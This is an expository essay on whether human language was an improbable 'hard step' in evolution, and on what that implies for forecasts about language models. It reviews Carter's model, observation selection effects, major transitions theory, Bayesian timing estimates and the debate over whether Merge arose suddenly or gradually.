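# Human Language as a Hard Step in Evolution, and What It Means for Language Models

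## Hard steps in evolution and why they matter for predicting AI

Human language is a system of communication in which people combine words into an unlimited number of sentences. Animal signals mostly concern the sender's own present situation. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, follow the biologist Eörs Szathmáry in identifying three features of human language: speakers can refer to things that are absent or imaginary, most words stand for their objects only by convention, and a complex syntax ties the words together. The language capacity is the biological and cognitive ability to acquire and use a human language. A child of Finnish parents who grows up among Swahili speakers will speak Swahili, because children inherit this capacity and not a particular language.

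As far as anyone knows, language has evolved in only one lineage in Earth's roughly 4.5 billion years. Some scientists suspect that almost no planets with life have produced a creature that talks. If they are right, does it follow that talking machines are hard to build?

Engineers can now build computer programs, called language models, that write fluent text. A language model estimates, from the text so far, which piece of text is likely to come next, and by doing this repeatedly it can write answers, essays and conversation. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It is not obvious whether the fluency of these models should have surprised anyone. The answer matters for forecasts about the abilities that machines still lack, because people have long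 used the history of life to judge how difficult artificial intelligence (AI) will be.

### Hard steps and easy steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the idea of a hard step in 1983. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) describes it as a change that was essential to the emergence of intelligent observers but unlikely to happen in the time available. A hard step depends on a chance combination of events that would eventually occur if time were unlimited. An easy step may be just as essential, but its average waiting time is short compared with the time the planet is habitable, so it is almost certain to happen.

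In Carter's example, two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws of a die but hard to get in a dozen, because the average wait is 42 throws. Whether an evolutionary step is hard therefore depends on how its average waiting time compares with the time available. The same change could be hard on a planet with a short habitable period and easy on one that stays habitable far longer.

The reason for suspecting that hard steps exist is a coincidence between two timescales. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) retraces Carter's argument from it. Intelligent life took between four and five billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about ten billion years, the same order of magnitude. Carter assumed that the biological processes that set the first figure are unrelated to the nuclear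 physics that sets the second, so the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence is unlikely to match the life of a star. Most likely, that average is either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence appeared here by luck.

Mills and colleagues dispute the part of Carter's argument that rules out a short average time. In their alternative, there are no hard steps. The Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of their necessary predecessors, and it became fit for each in turn at the slow pace of geology. Humans then arrived late because the conditions they needed did. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative, not to have refuted Carter. The alternative is a serious one because Carter's inference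 assumes that nothing much delayed an otherwise quick process.

### The observation selection effect

The existence of humans is not evidence against the idea that human-level minds are hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* by describing two possible universes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce such minds. In the other, they require extraordinary luck, and only one planet with life in 10^1000 has them. Every civilization in either universe will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

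This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where everything they require has already happened, however unlikely it was. It does not affect every trait equally. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, people would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that it is not absurdly hard. The same inference fails for intelligence and for anything else that observers require. If being an observer of the relevant kind requires language, the inference fails for language too.

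The selection effect also distorts dates. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a thought experiment from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) applied the reasoning to the major events in the history of life. Someone has to open five locks by blind trial and error. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five, so the average times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, you could guess which lock was which from how long each took to open in a single attempt.

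Now suppose each person has one hour to open all five locks, and we record only the successes. In Hanson's illustration, one successful person's times are 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are still recognizable, but the three hard ones are not, even though one of them normally takes a hundred times longer than another. This is because anyone who took more than an hour is excluded. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a lock that takes a million years on average would take successful people an average of only 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Among hard locks, difficulty therefore affects how many people succeed but has almost no effect on how long the successful ones take.

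### The timing model

The arithmetic behind the locks is short. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a habitable window of length T, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year. The chance that one step happens within a time t is then roughly proportional to t, and the chance that all n happen within t is proportional to t^n. Among the rare planets that finish before the window closes, the fraction that had already finished by time t is

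(t/T)^n.

The rates of the individual steps cancel out of this fraction because they change the number of planets that succeed early and the number that succeed late by the same factor. The fraction implies that the last step happens, on average, at nT/(n+1), which leaves T/(n+1) of the window unused. The earlier steps also fall, on average, at intervals of T/(n+1).

Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.2 billion years and intelligence requires four hard steps. On planets where all four happen, they occur on average at 1.04, 2.08, 3.12 and 4.16 billion years, leaving about 1.04 billion years after the last. Only one in sixteen of these planets, (1/2)^4, completes the steps in the first half of its habitable life. So if intelligence requires several hard steps, observers should expect to find themselves late in their planet's habitable life, roughly where humans are.

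Researchers have also used the formula to estimate the number of steps, n, from the time left. If the Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and will stay habitable for about one billion more, n is 4.4 divided by 1, or between four and five. Carter first proposed only one or two steps because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen steadily, another five billion years. By 2007 he assumed about one billion years remained and preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

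The more recent *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) modelled how plants, rock weathering and climate will interact as the Sun brightens. It found that land plants might last up to 1.86 billion more years before heat, rather than a shortage of carbon dioxide, kills them. That figure lowers n to about 2.4.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The spread around the averages is about as large as the averages. In the four-step example, the time left over has a mean of 1.04 billion years and a standard deviation of about 0.85 billion. The formula is more useful for ruling out large numbers of steps than for distinguishing between small ones, and even its evidence against large numbers is weak. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would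 have done so as early as the Earth did, so the Earth's timing doesn't rule out seven steps.

The number of hard steps, n, also doesn't measure how improbable the whole history was. Graham and colleagues note that intelligent life could be extremely rare even with just one hard step, since that step could be arbitrarily improbable. The formula assumes that each step can be retried until it succeeds. In the blog post *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson distinguishes these "try-try" steps from "try-once" steps, which get only one chance. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case much like the second kind, in which some early nervous system design takes over every niche. If that design can't develop into a human-level mind, the planet never gets one. Such dead ends reduce the number of planets with intelligence without changing the timing of the steps on planets that succeed.

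### From evolution's difficulty to the engineers' difficulty

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued from human evolution to the feasibility of AI. Moravec compared the situation to that of early aviation, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Shulman and Bostrom break one version of the case, which they name the argument from problem difficulty, into four premises and a conclusion. In paraphrase:

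1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will build such a machine before too long.

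Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The selection effect undermines the second, which infers that because human intelligence evolved, it was not hard for evolution to produce. Observers would find that it had evolved whether or not it was hard.

If human-level intelligence includes the ability to talk, and talking was a hard step, then human intelligence was hard for evolution and the second premise is false. The chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances of the separate steps, so one very improbable step makes the whole chain improbable, however readily everything else evolves. The premise would be false even though many animals evolved good eyesight, memory and tool use.

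If the second premise is false, that removes a reason for optimism about AI but doesn't give a reason for pessimism. The third premise is only that what is easy for evolution is manageable for engineers. Concluding that machines will struggle with language requires a different premise, that whatever is hard for evolution is also hard for engineers, which is false as a general rule. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution to create and relatively easy for modern civilization. Natural selection explores small variations on existing organisms, each of which has to survive. Engineers have less time and smaller numbers, but they have theory and foresight, and they can start from a finished product. According to the bypass argument, an AI need not repeat an improbable evolutionary step when it can learn from what that step produced, which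 for language means an enormous stock of text.

Evolution can give at most an upper bound on how difficult a problem is. If blind search solved the problem readily, directed search ought to do no worse. A hard step removes that bound, leaving engineers with only their own record of progress to go by. Even the bound depends on some confidence in engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom say this confidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that anyone confident enough in the ingenuity of programmers doesn't need the argument.

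Hard steps do more to weaken a second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which proposes that engineers rerun natural selection on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. They judged that another century of growth in computing power would not close the gap without large savings from more efficient search. Those figures assume that simulating evolution on one Earth is enough. If language was a hard step, engineers would have to simulate a great many Earths to be confident that language would evolve on at least one.

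### Two ways of reasoning from one's own existence

How much the second premise is weakened depends on what observers should conclude from the fact that they exist, which is an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who knows all this finds that their room is among the first ten and has to judge how the coin landed.

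Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. In the coin case, this gives heads a probability of 100/101, because a low room number is certain after heads and rare after tails. In the case of evolution, the mere existence of humans is then no evidence of how easy or hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since all intelligent beings come from planets where it did. The origin of intelligence, or of language, could therefore still have been hard.

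Under the self-indication assumption, observers should favour, other things being equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist. In the coin case, this preference exactly offsets the evidence of the low room number, so heads and tails are equally likely. Applied to evolution, the assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where that is true contains vastly more observers like us. Someone who accepts the assumption and starts out thinking the two universes described above are equally likely would end up thinking the easy one is 10^1000 times as likely as the other.

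So a defender of the self-indication assumption can dismiss the idea that language was a very hard step almost without consulting the fossil record. Many people will see that as a fault in the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle whether to accept it, but they advise people who want their views to depend on the evidence to adopt a different assumption. The evolutionary record then helps determine how hard the language step was.

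Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn, remember and use tools, and the last ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The selection effect doesn't require clever animals outside the human line, so their existence is evidence that this much intelligence evolves without great luck once nervous systems are in place. But this evidence doesn't extend to language. There could still be a hard step in the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals share, and another between crows or chimpanzees and humans.

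Shulman and Bostrom use the timing model to infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. In the four-step example, hard steps tend to lie about a billion years apart, and the chance that the third fell within six million years of the fourth is around 0.4%. Language is not the only candidate for a hard step in this period. Carter's first proposal, in 1983, was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Within this model, anyone who says language was a hard step has to treat every other change on the way from ape to human as easy, or as part of the same step.

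## How language came to be counted as a hard step

Carter did not name language among his hard steps. His candidates for the last step were a breakthrough in the brain and, later, the rise of civilization. Language entered the discussion largely through a list that two evolutionary theorists had drawn up for another purpose.

### Language as a major transition

In *The major evolutionary transitions*, the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith (1995) note that no theory predicts an increase in complexity over time, yet animals and plants are more complex than single cells. They propose that this complexity arose through eight "major transitions", each of which changed how living things store and transmit information. The transitions include the first chromosomes, the genetic code, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sex, many-celled bodies and colonies such as those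 of ants. The last is the change from primate societies to human societies with language.

Language is counted as a hard step because it is a second system of inheritance, alongside genes. According to *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015), new systems of inheritance begin with limited heredity, meaning they can pass on far fewer types than there are individuals. Some become more powerful by developing unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever exist.

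Genes have unlimited heredity because they combine a few parts in long sequences. A stretch of DNA a hundred letters long can take 4^100 forms, or about 10^60. Language works the same way. Someone who knows 10,000 words could string ten of them together in 10^40 ways. If only one string in a trillion made sense, that would still leave 10^28 sentences, far more than the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived could have spoken. Animals also learn from one another, but their traditions pass on far less. Szathmáry lists animal cultures as a transition that has remained "in bud".

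A new system of inheritance also changes what can evolve afterwards. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have spread simply because they kept cooperating genes together, but which then allowed organisms to develop networks of genes that were out of reach for separate genes. By the same reasoning, language could be a major transition even if the first speakers gained little from it.

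Szathmáry's 2015 revision cut the list to seven transitions, kept language, and divided each transition into phases. For language, the first words appear alongside confrontational scavenging, in which groups of early humans drove predators away from carcasses. A protolanguage follows, in groups where grandmothers helped raise the young. Complex syntax comes last, alongside competition between groups with different cultures. Each stage is useful, and the account does not require any of them to have been a rare accident.

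### Why a major transition need not be a hard step

Szathmáry repeats a joke by the biologist David Queller that the theory of major transitions is two books, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". In the cooperation half of the theory, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit and can then reproduce only as parts of it. For example, mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only inside other cells.

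Language fits this half badly, because people who talk still have children of their own and villages do not reproduce the way bodies do. As Mills and colleagues recount, critics complained that the original list had no theoretical unity, and in 2021 the biologist Matthew Herron proposed a stricter one. Herron counts only events that produced a new population of evolutionary individuals. His list includes the origins of cells, chromosomes, eukaryotes and insect societies, but not language.

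Szathmáry thinks the theory needs both halves and calls this "a feature rather than a bug". He also thinks human groups have undergone a change of the cooperative kind, since large numbers of unrelated people negotiate a division of labour. Researchers still dispute whether this makes a society an individual. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe as controversial the idea that a society may come to relate to its members as an organism relates to its cells. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human history may contain major transitions but no transitions in individuality.

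This dispute has little bearing on which events count as hard steps, because an event left off Herron's list can still be both necessary for humans and very unlikely. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* points out that the genetic code also fails the stricter test, since it too changed how information is passed on without creating a new kind of individual. Yet the genetic code was one of the two hard steps that Carter suggested in 1983.

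Mills and colleagues argue that using the major transitions as a list of hard steps is a category error. A major transition need not be essential to human evolution or improbable in the time available. Naked mole-rat societies qualify as a major transition, but human evolution did not depend on them. Many-celled bodies evolved many times, so they cannot have been very improbable in general. Conversely, oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a popular candidate for a hard step but is not a major transition.

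This objection is correct, but it doesn't show that language was easy. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not choose their transitions for being improbable, so their 1995 list is not evidence about how probable language was.

### The last place on the lists

Mills and colleagues also compared eight lists of hard steps published between 1983 and 2021, each with two to ten steps. Only the origin of life and the arrival of humans appear on all eight, the latter under names such as "human intelligence" and "civilization".

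The agreement about humans is less impressive than it looks, because the model describes how a planet comes to have observers, and whoever applies it to the Earth will tend to put the arrival of observers at the end. Carter's six-step scenario begins with the origin of life, followed by photosynthesizing bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion, sex about 1.2 billion and large animals about 0.6 billion. He took the four dated steps from the palaeontologist William Schopf, and their roughly equal spacing suits the model. He gives no comparable argument for the sixth step, which "will in any case be our own recent emergence" as large-brained animals.

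In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step must have happened only once, depend on many genes and be essential for an intelligent species. The gene requirement was meant to rule out traits that only appear to be unique. If a trait depends on many genes, they reasoned, a lineage that lost it should still carry traces, so a trait found in only one lineage probably arose only there. Human language plausibly meets all three requirements. But an evolutionary singularity, a trait known to have originated only once, could have explanations other than improbability.

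Language became an explicit entry on lists of hard steps when researchers combined Carter's reasoning with the literature on major transitions. Hanson applied Carter's reasoning to the major transitions in 1998. Ten years later, Andrew Watson, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, estimated that there were fewer than ten very difficult steps, with four as the best guess. He matched them with some of the major transitions, and his last step was intelligent life with an established language. Language is therefore listed explicitly partly because researchers treated major transitions as hard steps, a substitution that Mills and colleagues reject.

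### A Bayesian estimate

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, by Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), contains the most detailed calculation that includes language. They use four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and language and intelligence, which they treat as one event. They chose these because humans could not have existed without them and because scientists are very unsure how often such events happen. They date language and intelligence to approximately the present, since *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago and the earliest art is about 80,000 years old.

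Earlier researchers had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fix the number and estimate how long each transition takes on average. They give transition i a constant chance per year of happening once the one before it has happened, and call its average waiting time β_i. If the transitions took times t_1 to t_n in our own history, the likelihood of those times is the product of the terms

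(1/β_i) e^(−t_i/β_i).

To correct for the observation selection effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide the product by the probability that all n transitions happen within the habitable window of length T. As the average waits become very long, the product and the probability shrink at the same rate, so their ratio approaches n!/T^n. The dates we observe therefore remain about as likely however improbable the transitions were.

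The dates of the transitions barely help distinguish long average waits from endless ones. In the main version of the model, the Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years. Life appears 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion and sex 1.2 billion, so the four waits, the last ending with intelligent life, were 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. If those were also the average waits, the corrected likelihood would be only about 1.3 times as high as if the average waits were endless. The dates are strong evidence against very short waits, because if all four transitions typically took a million years, intelligent life should have appeared billions of years ago.

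The result then depends on the prior, meaning how probable each waiting time is assumed to be before looking at the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each tenfold range of waiting times, so a wait of one to ten million years is as probable as a wait of one to ten billion. They allow waits from a few minutes, roughly the doubling time of a fast-growing bacterium, to 10^10 billion years.

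That range covers 24 powers of ten, and more than nine of them lie above the 5.2 billion years available. So before any fossil evidence, each transition has about a 39% chance of being a hard step, and the chance that at least one of the four is hard is about 86%. The dates then rule out most of the short waits but not the long ones.

The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the probability that the waiting times are short enough to give a planet like the Earth more than the stated chance of completing the transitions.

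| Transitions included | More than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 10^12 | More than 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, before using the dates | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| All four | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| All four, with earlier dates for life and sex and a longer window | 0.0027 | 0.056 | 0.26 |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex | 0.0056 | 0.080 | 0.34 |
| Life, eukaryotes, language and intelligence | 0.0022 | 0.059 | 0.30 |
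| Life, language and intelligence | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

With all four transitions, only 0.03% of the probability falls on waiting times that give a planet more than a 1% chance of success. About 89% falls on waiting times that give it less than one chance in 10^24, and the observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars.

These figures depend heavily on the longest wait the prior allows. For half of the probability to fall on waiting times with more than a 1% chance of success, that limit would have to come down from 10^10 billion years to about ten billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable when so little is known about how the transitions happened. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but the dates can't distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one a million times longer, so the relative probability of the two depends only on the prior. Snyder-Beattie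 and colleagues also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption, which favours universes with many observers, would greatly undermine their conclusion.

The calculation provides even less evidence about language in particular. Without language and intelligence, the share in the first column is 0.0056, so intelligent life looks rare either way. Adding them lowers the share to 0.0003, but adding any other necessary transition that arrived after a long wait would also lower it. The model's only inputs about language are that it was necessary for intelligence and that it arrived recently. It includes nothing about grammar, brains or the communication of other animals.

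The argument that language could take an extremely long time to evolve is separate from the calculation. If a transition needs N two-way choices all to come out right, and nothing favours the right ones along the way, its chance falls as 2^−N, to about one in a trillion for forty choices. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language could be like this if Merge, the central operation in Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, required a specific combination of mutations that were useless on their own. They also cite the opposing view that selection built up language gradually, as it did the eye.

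Another difficulty is that the model assigns language a wait of 1.2 billion years, starting with the first sexually reproducing organisms, long before there were animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago, and vertebrates could not move onto land until there was enough oxygen. Short waits became much more probable, but over 60% of the probability still fell on waiting times that made intelligent life less likely than one in 10^12. They did not test a much later start, such as when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

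### One place in the human lineage

The split between humans and chimpanzees about six million years ago is a natural place to start because so many distinctive human traits have appeared since. Shulman and Bostrom derive their limit of one hard step in that period from a short calculation.

Suppose there were four hard steps and the last came 4.2 billion years into the habitable window. Because a hard step is equally unlikely in every year, the dates of the three earlier steps are distributed like three points chosen uniformly at random from those 4.2 billion years. Each earlier step has a probability of 1 − 6/4200, or 0.99857, of falling before the final six million years, so all three do with probability 0.99857^3, or 0.9957. The chance that at least one falls within the final six million years is about 0.4%.

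Changing the number of steps makes little difference. The chance that another hard step fell within the last six million years is about 0.9% with seven hard steps and 1.3% with ten. With four steps, the chance that three fell within that period is about six in a million. The chance of another hard step rises quickly over longer periods, to almost 5% for the last 65 million years and about 22% for the 340 million years since vertebrates came onto land. Hard steps in the early history of land animals therefore fit the model much more easily than two hard steps in the human lineage.

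The 0.4% is the chance of such a coincidence if there were four hard steps, not the probability that both language and some other human trait were hard. Someone with strong independent evidence for two hard steps could accept the coincidence. Without such evidence, only one human trait can be counted as a hard step. Most published lists use a broad label such as "intelligence", which avoids the choice between language and the growth of the brain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid it by combining intelligence with language.

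Treating language as the hard step raises a further problem. If a large brain had to come first and was easy to evolve, some animal should have had one long ago, unless something else held it back. Language, being hard, would then typically have appeared hundreds of millions of years later. Yet the human brain grew to its present size, and language appeared, within the same six million years. Defenders of this view can reply that the brain grew because of language, that the two were parts of one step, or that something else delayed both.

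### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps, but they concede that the hard-steps model fits the dates well. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

In their alternative, each of these events had an environmental window, a period when conditions allowed it to happen and the result to survive. Oxygen is their main example. Photosynthesis produced it, but it became a permanent part of the atmosphere only between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Before then, the air held too little for eukaryotes and animals. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere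 reached that level reliably only about 400 to 420 million years ago, so the Earth has been fit for humans for about 9% of its history. Open fires need at least 88% of today's level.

This account works only if the changes in the environment were themselves probable. Some models of the Earth's chemistry suggest that oxygen was bound to rise to modern levels eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. If the rise was instead a lucky event, it was itself a hard step, though a geological one, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. They expect telescopes to help settle the question. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

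Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already argued that any such model must explain the delay before each transition, and that chance is the simplest explanation for all the delays. Oxygen partly meets this requirement, since it can explain why eukaryotes, animals and humans did not appear in the Earth's first two billion years.

The window for humans had been open for about 400 million years before anyone spoke, so its opening explains much less about language. Mills and colleagues mention other conditions that changed over the Earth's history, including temperature and carbon dioxide, but don't connect any of them with language. They may not need to, because 400 million years is enough time for many ordinary evolutionary steps. Whether language also needed a rare accident depends on whether ordinary steps could lead to it.

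## Did language arise suddenly or gradually?

Linguists and biologists have long disagreed about whether ordinary steps could have led to language. On a saltational account, the decisive part of the language capacity appeared in one or very few steps, while on a gradualist account, the capacity grew through many intermediate stages, each useful. The dispute bears on the hard-steps argument less directly than it seems to, because a sudden change can be likely and a slow one very unlikely.

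### Merge and the case for one small change

The best-known account of a sudden origin comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), written with Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, they argue that language is fundamentally a system for building structured thoughts. People can express those thoughts in speech, signs or touch, but on this view communication is only one use of language, and the evolution of animal signals reveals little about how language began.

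The core of the system is an operation that Chomsky calls Merge. It takes two items and puts them together as a set. From *the* and *apples* it makes {the, apples}. It can also take a set that it has already made, which gives sentences their nested structure. *Mary thinks boys ate the apples* needs five applications:

1. {the, apples}
2. {ate, {the, apples}}
3. {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}
4. {thinks, {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}}
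5. {Mary, {thinks, {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}}}

The third set is a sentence, and the fifth contains it. Two more applications would give *Tom says Mary thinks boys ate the apples*, and the operation has no built-in limit. The grouping also affects the meaning. In *old men and women*, the women are old if *old* combines with the whole phrase *men and women*, but they may be any age if *old* combines with *men* alone.

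Merge can also combine a set with something already inside it. For example, it can turn {boys, {eat, what}} into {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the first *what*, as in *guess what boys eat*, but listeners also understand it as the thing eaten. Linguists call this displacement. Bolhuis and colleagues consider it a strength of the theory that displacement needs no separate rule.

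Bolhuis and colleagues argue that most of what language requires existed long before humans did. Mammals in general, for example, may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*. In their view, earlier species lacked Merge, a way to express its results, and the word-like concepts for it to combine. They describe the change as relatively minor. That is plausible for Merge but not obviously for all three, and they only speculate that some of the concepts came earlier.

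Proponents of a sudden origin have several reasons for thinking the change was recent and quick. The earliest undisputed symbolic objects are about 100,000 years old, much younger than *Homo sapiens*. Nobody has confirmed any difference between human groups in children's ability to learn a first language. Evolution can also work fast, as it did when adults in dairying societies became able to digest milk.

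These facts don't show whether language arose in one step or several. The uniformity of children suggests only that the language capacity was complete before human populations separated. *What Is the Origin Story of Language?* (Hurt, June 2026) reports that Tattersall, a palaeoanthropologist, still argues for a sudden origin. But it also describes a recent study, co-authored by Tattersall, that found rapid changes in about 30 genes linked to cognition in an ancestor we share with Neanderthals. If those changes prepared the brain for language, the preparation took more than one mutation.

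Berwick and Chomsky's main argument for a single step is logical. An operation either can or cannot apply to its own output, and if it can, the number of possible sentences is infinite. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, they write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". In *Noam Chomsky on the Evolution of Language* (Arana, 2026), an interview published many years after it took place, Chomsky concludes that one individual acquired the ability and passed it on to their offspring.

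That individual would have had nobody to talk to. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by proposing that Merge first improved private thinking, so a single carrier could benefit from it.

### Whether Merge has a half-way form

Martins and Boeckx (2019) argue in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that even if Merge is an indivisible operation, it doesn't follow that it arose from a single mutation. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. Merge describes what speakers compute, so we can't infer from its simplicity how many genetic changes it took to build brain circuits that can do it. They point out that the single-mutation argument would also let one conclude that walking on two legs arose from a single mutation, because half-walking is hard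 to imagine. They add that they know of no new behaviour that arose from a single mutation.

Martins and Boeckx also suggest a possible half-way form. In *the cat the dog chased escaped*, the links between nouns and verbs are nested, since *the dog* goes with *chased* and *the cat* with *escaped*. Swiss German has sentences with the word order "we Hans the house helped paint", where *Hans* goes with *helped* and *the house* with *paint*, so the links cross. Keeping track of crossing links takes more memory. They suggest that external Merge, which combines two separate items, could have come first and produced the nested links. Internal Merge, which combines a set with one of its own parts, could have come thousands of years later and produced the crossing ones.

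Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that external and internal Merge are each more complex than Merge itself, which just forms a set from two items. External Merge adds the condition that the items be separate, and internal Merge adds the condition that one contain the other. An evolutionary history that began with the restricted versions would still need a later step to reach the simple one. They also reject the link between the two kinds of Merge and nested and crossing sentences, because *where are you going* uses internal Merge and its links are nested. Martins and Boeckx rely on a ranking of grammars by memory, but that ranking applies to strings of symbols in a fixed order, and sets have no order.

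Berwick and Chomsky's reply is a strong answer to the two-step proposal, but Martins and Boeckx offered that proposal only as an illustration. Berwick and Chomsky accept their general point that the number of evolutionary steps need not match the formal simplicity of an operation, and that many steps came before Merge. Their remaining argument is an appeal to simplicity: anyone who proposes extra steps immediately before Merge should have evidence for them. This is a reasonable rule for choosing between theories of grammar, but a weak guide to biology, where simple abilities often have complicated histories.

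Natural selection also doesn't require *infinite yield*. Someone who knew 1,000 words and could combine only two at a time could form a million ordered pairs, or a billion strings with three at a time. Most would be nonsense, but the rest would be useful, and natural selection can't favour sentences that nobody lives long enough to say. Chomsky distinguishes knowledge of a language from the memory that limits its use, so he would attribute any limit on how many words someone can combine to memory. But then the useful part of language could have grown gradually as memory improved, even if Merge had appeared all at once.

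Gradualists have tried to reconstruct the intermediate grammars. The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that our ancestors first used single words, then placed words side by side, and only later developed nested phrases and grammatical endings. He argued that modern languages preserve "living fossils" of the early stages. *Ouch* and *hello* are complete utterances with no grammar, and in compounds such as *doghouse* the listener has to work out how the two parts are related. Ljiljana Progovac extended the idea to expressions such as *problem solved* and *killjoy*, which pair one verb with one noun.

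*Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* (2026) uses such expressions to reconstruct an ancestral grammar whose sentences had just one noun and one verb. In such a grammar, *tiger kill* could mean either that the tiger killed something or that something killed the tiger. Languages then developed different ways to distinguish the one who acts from the one affected. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) makes a related criticism of Merge. Combining items in pairs, repeating the operation on its own output, and moving words to new positions are separate properties, and a grammar could have the first without the others.

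Living fossils such as *killjoy* show that a grammar without nested sentences can be useful, and a gradual route to language requires stages of that sort. They do not prove that human ancestors ever spoke this way, because the people who say *killjoy* have modern brains.

### One large mutation or several smaller ones

In 1990 the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom gave the classic argument that language evolved gradually. They argued that language, like the eye, has many parts that work together for a purpose, and that natural selection is the only known process that produces such systems. They expected selection to favour small improvements in grammar, just as it would favour an eye that saw slightly better. The argument explains why gradual evolution is possible, but it doesn't compare the probability of gradual evolution with the probability of a single large mutation.

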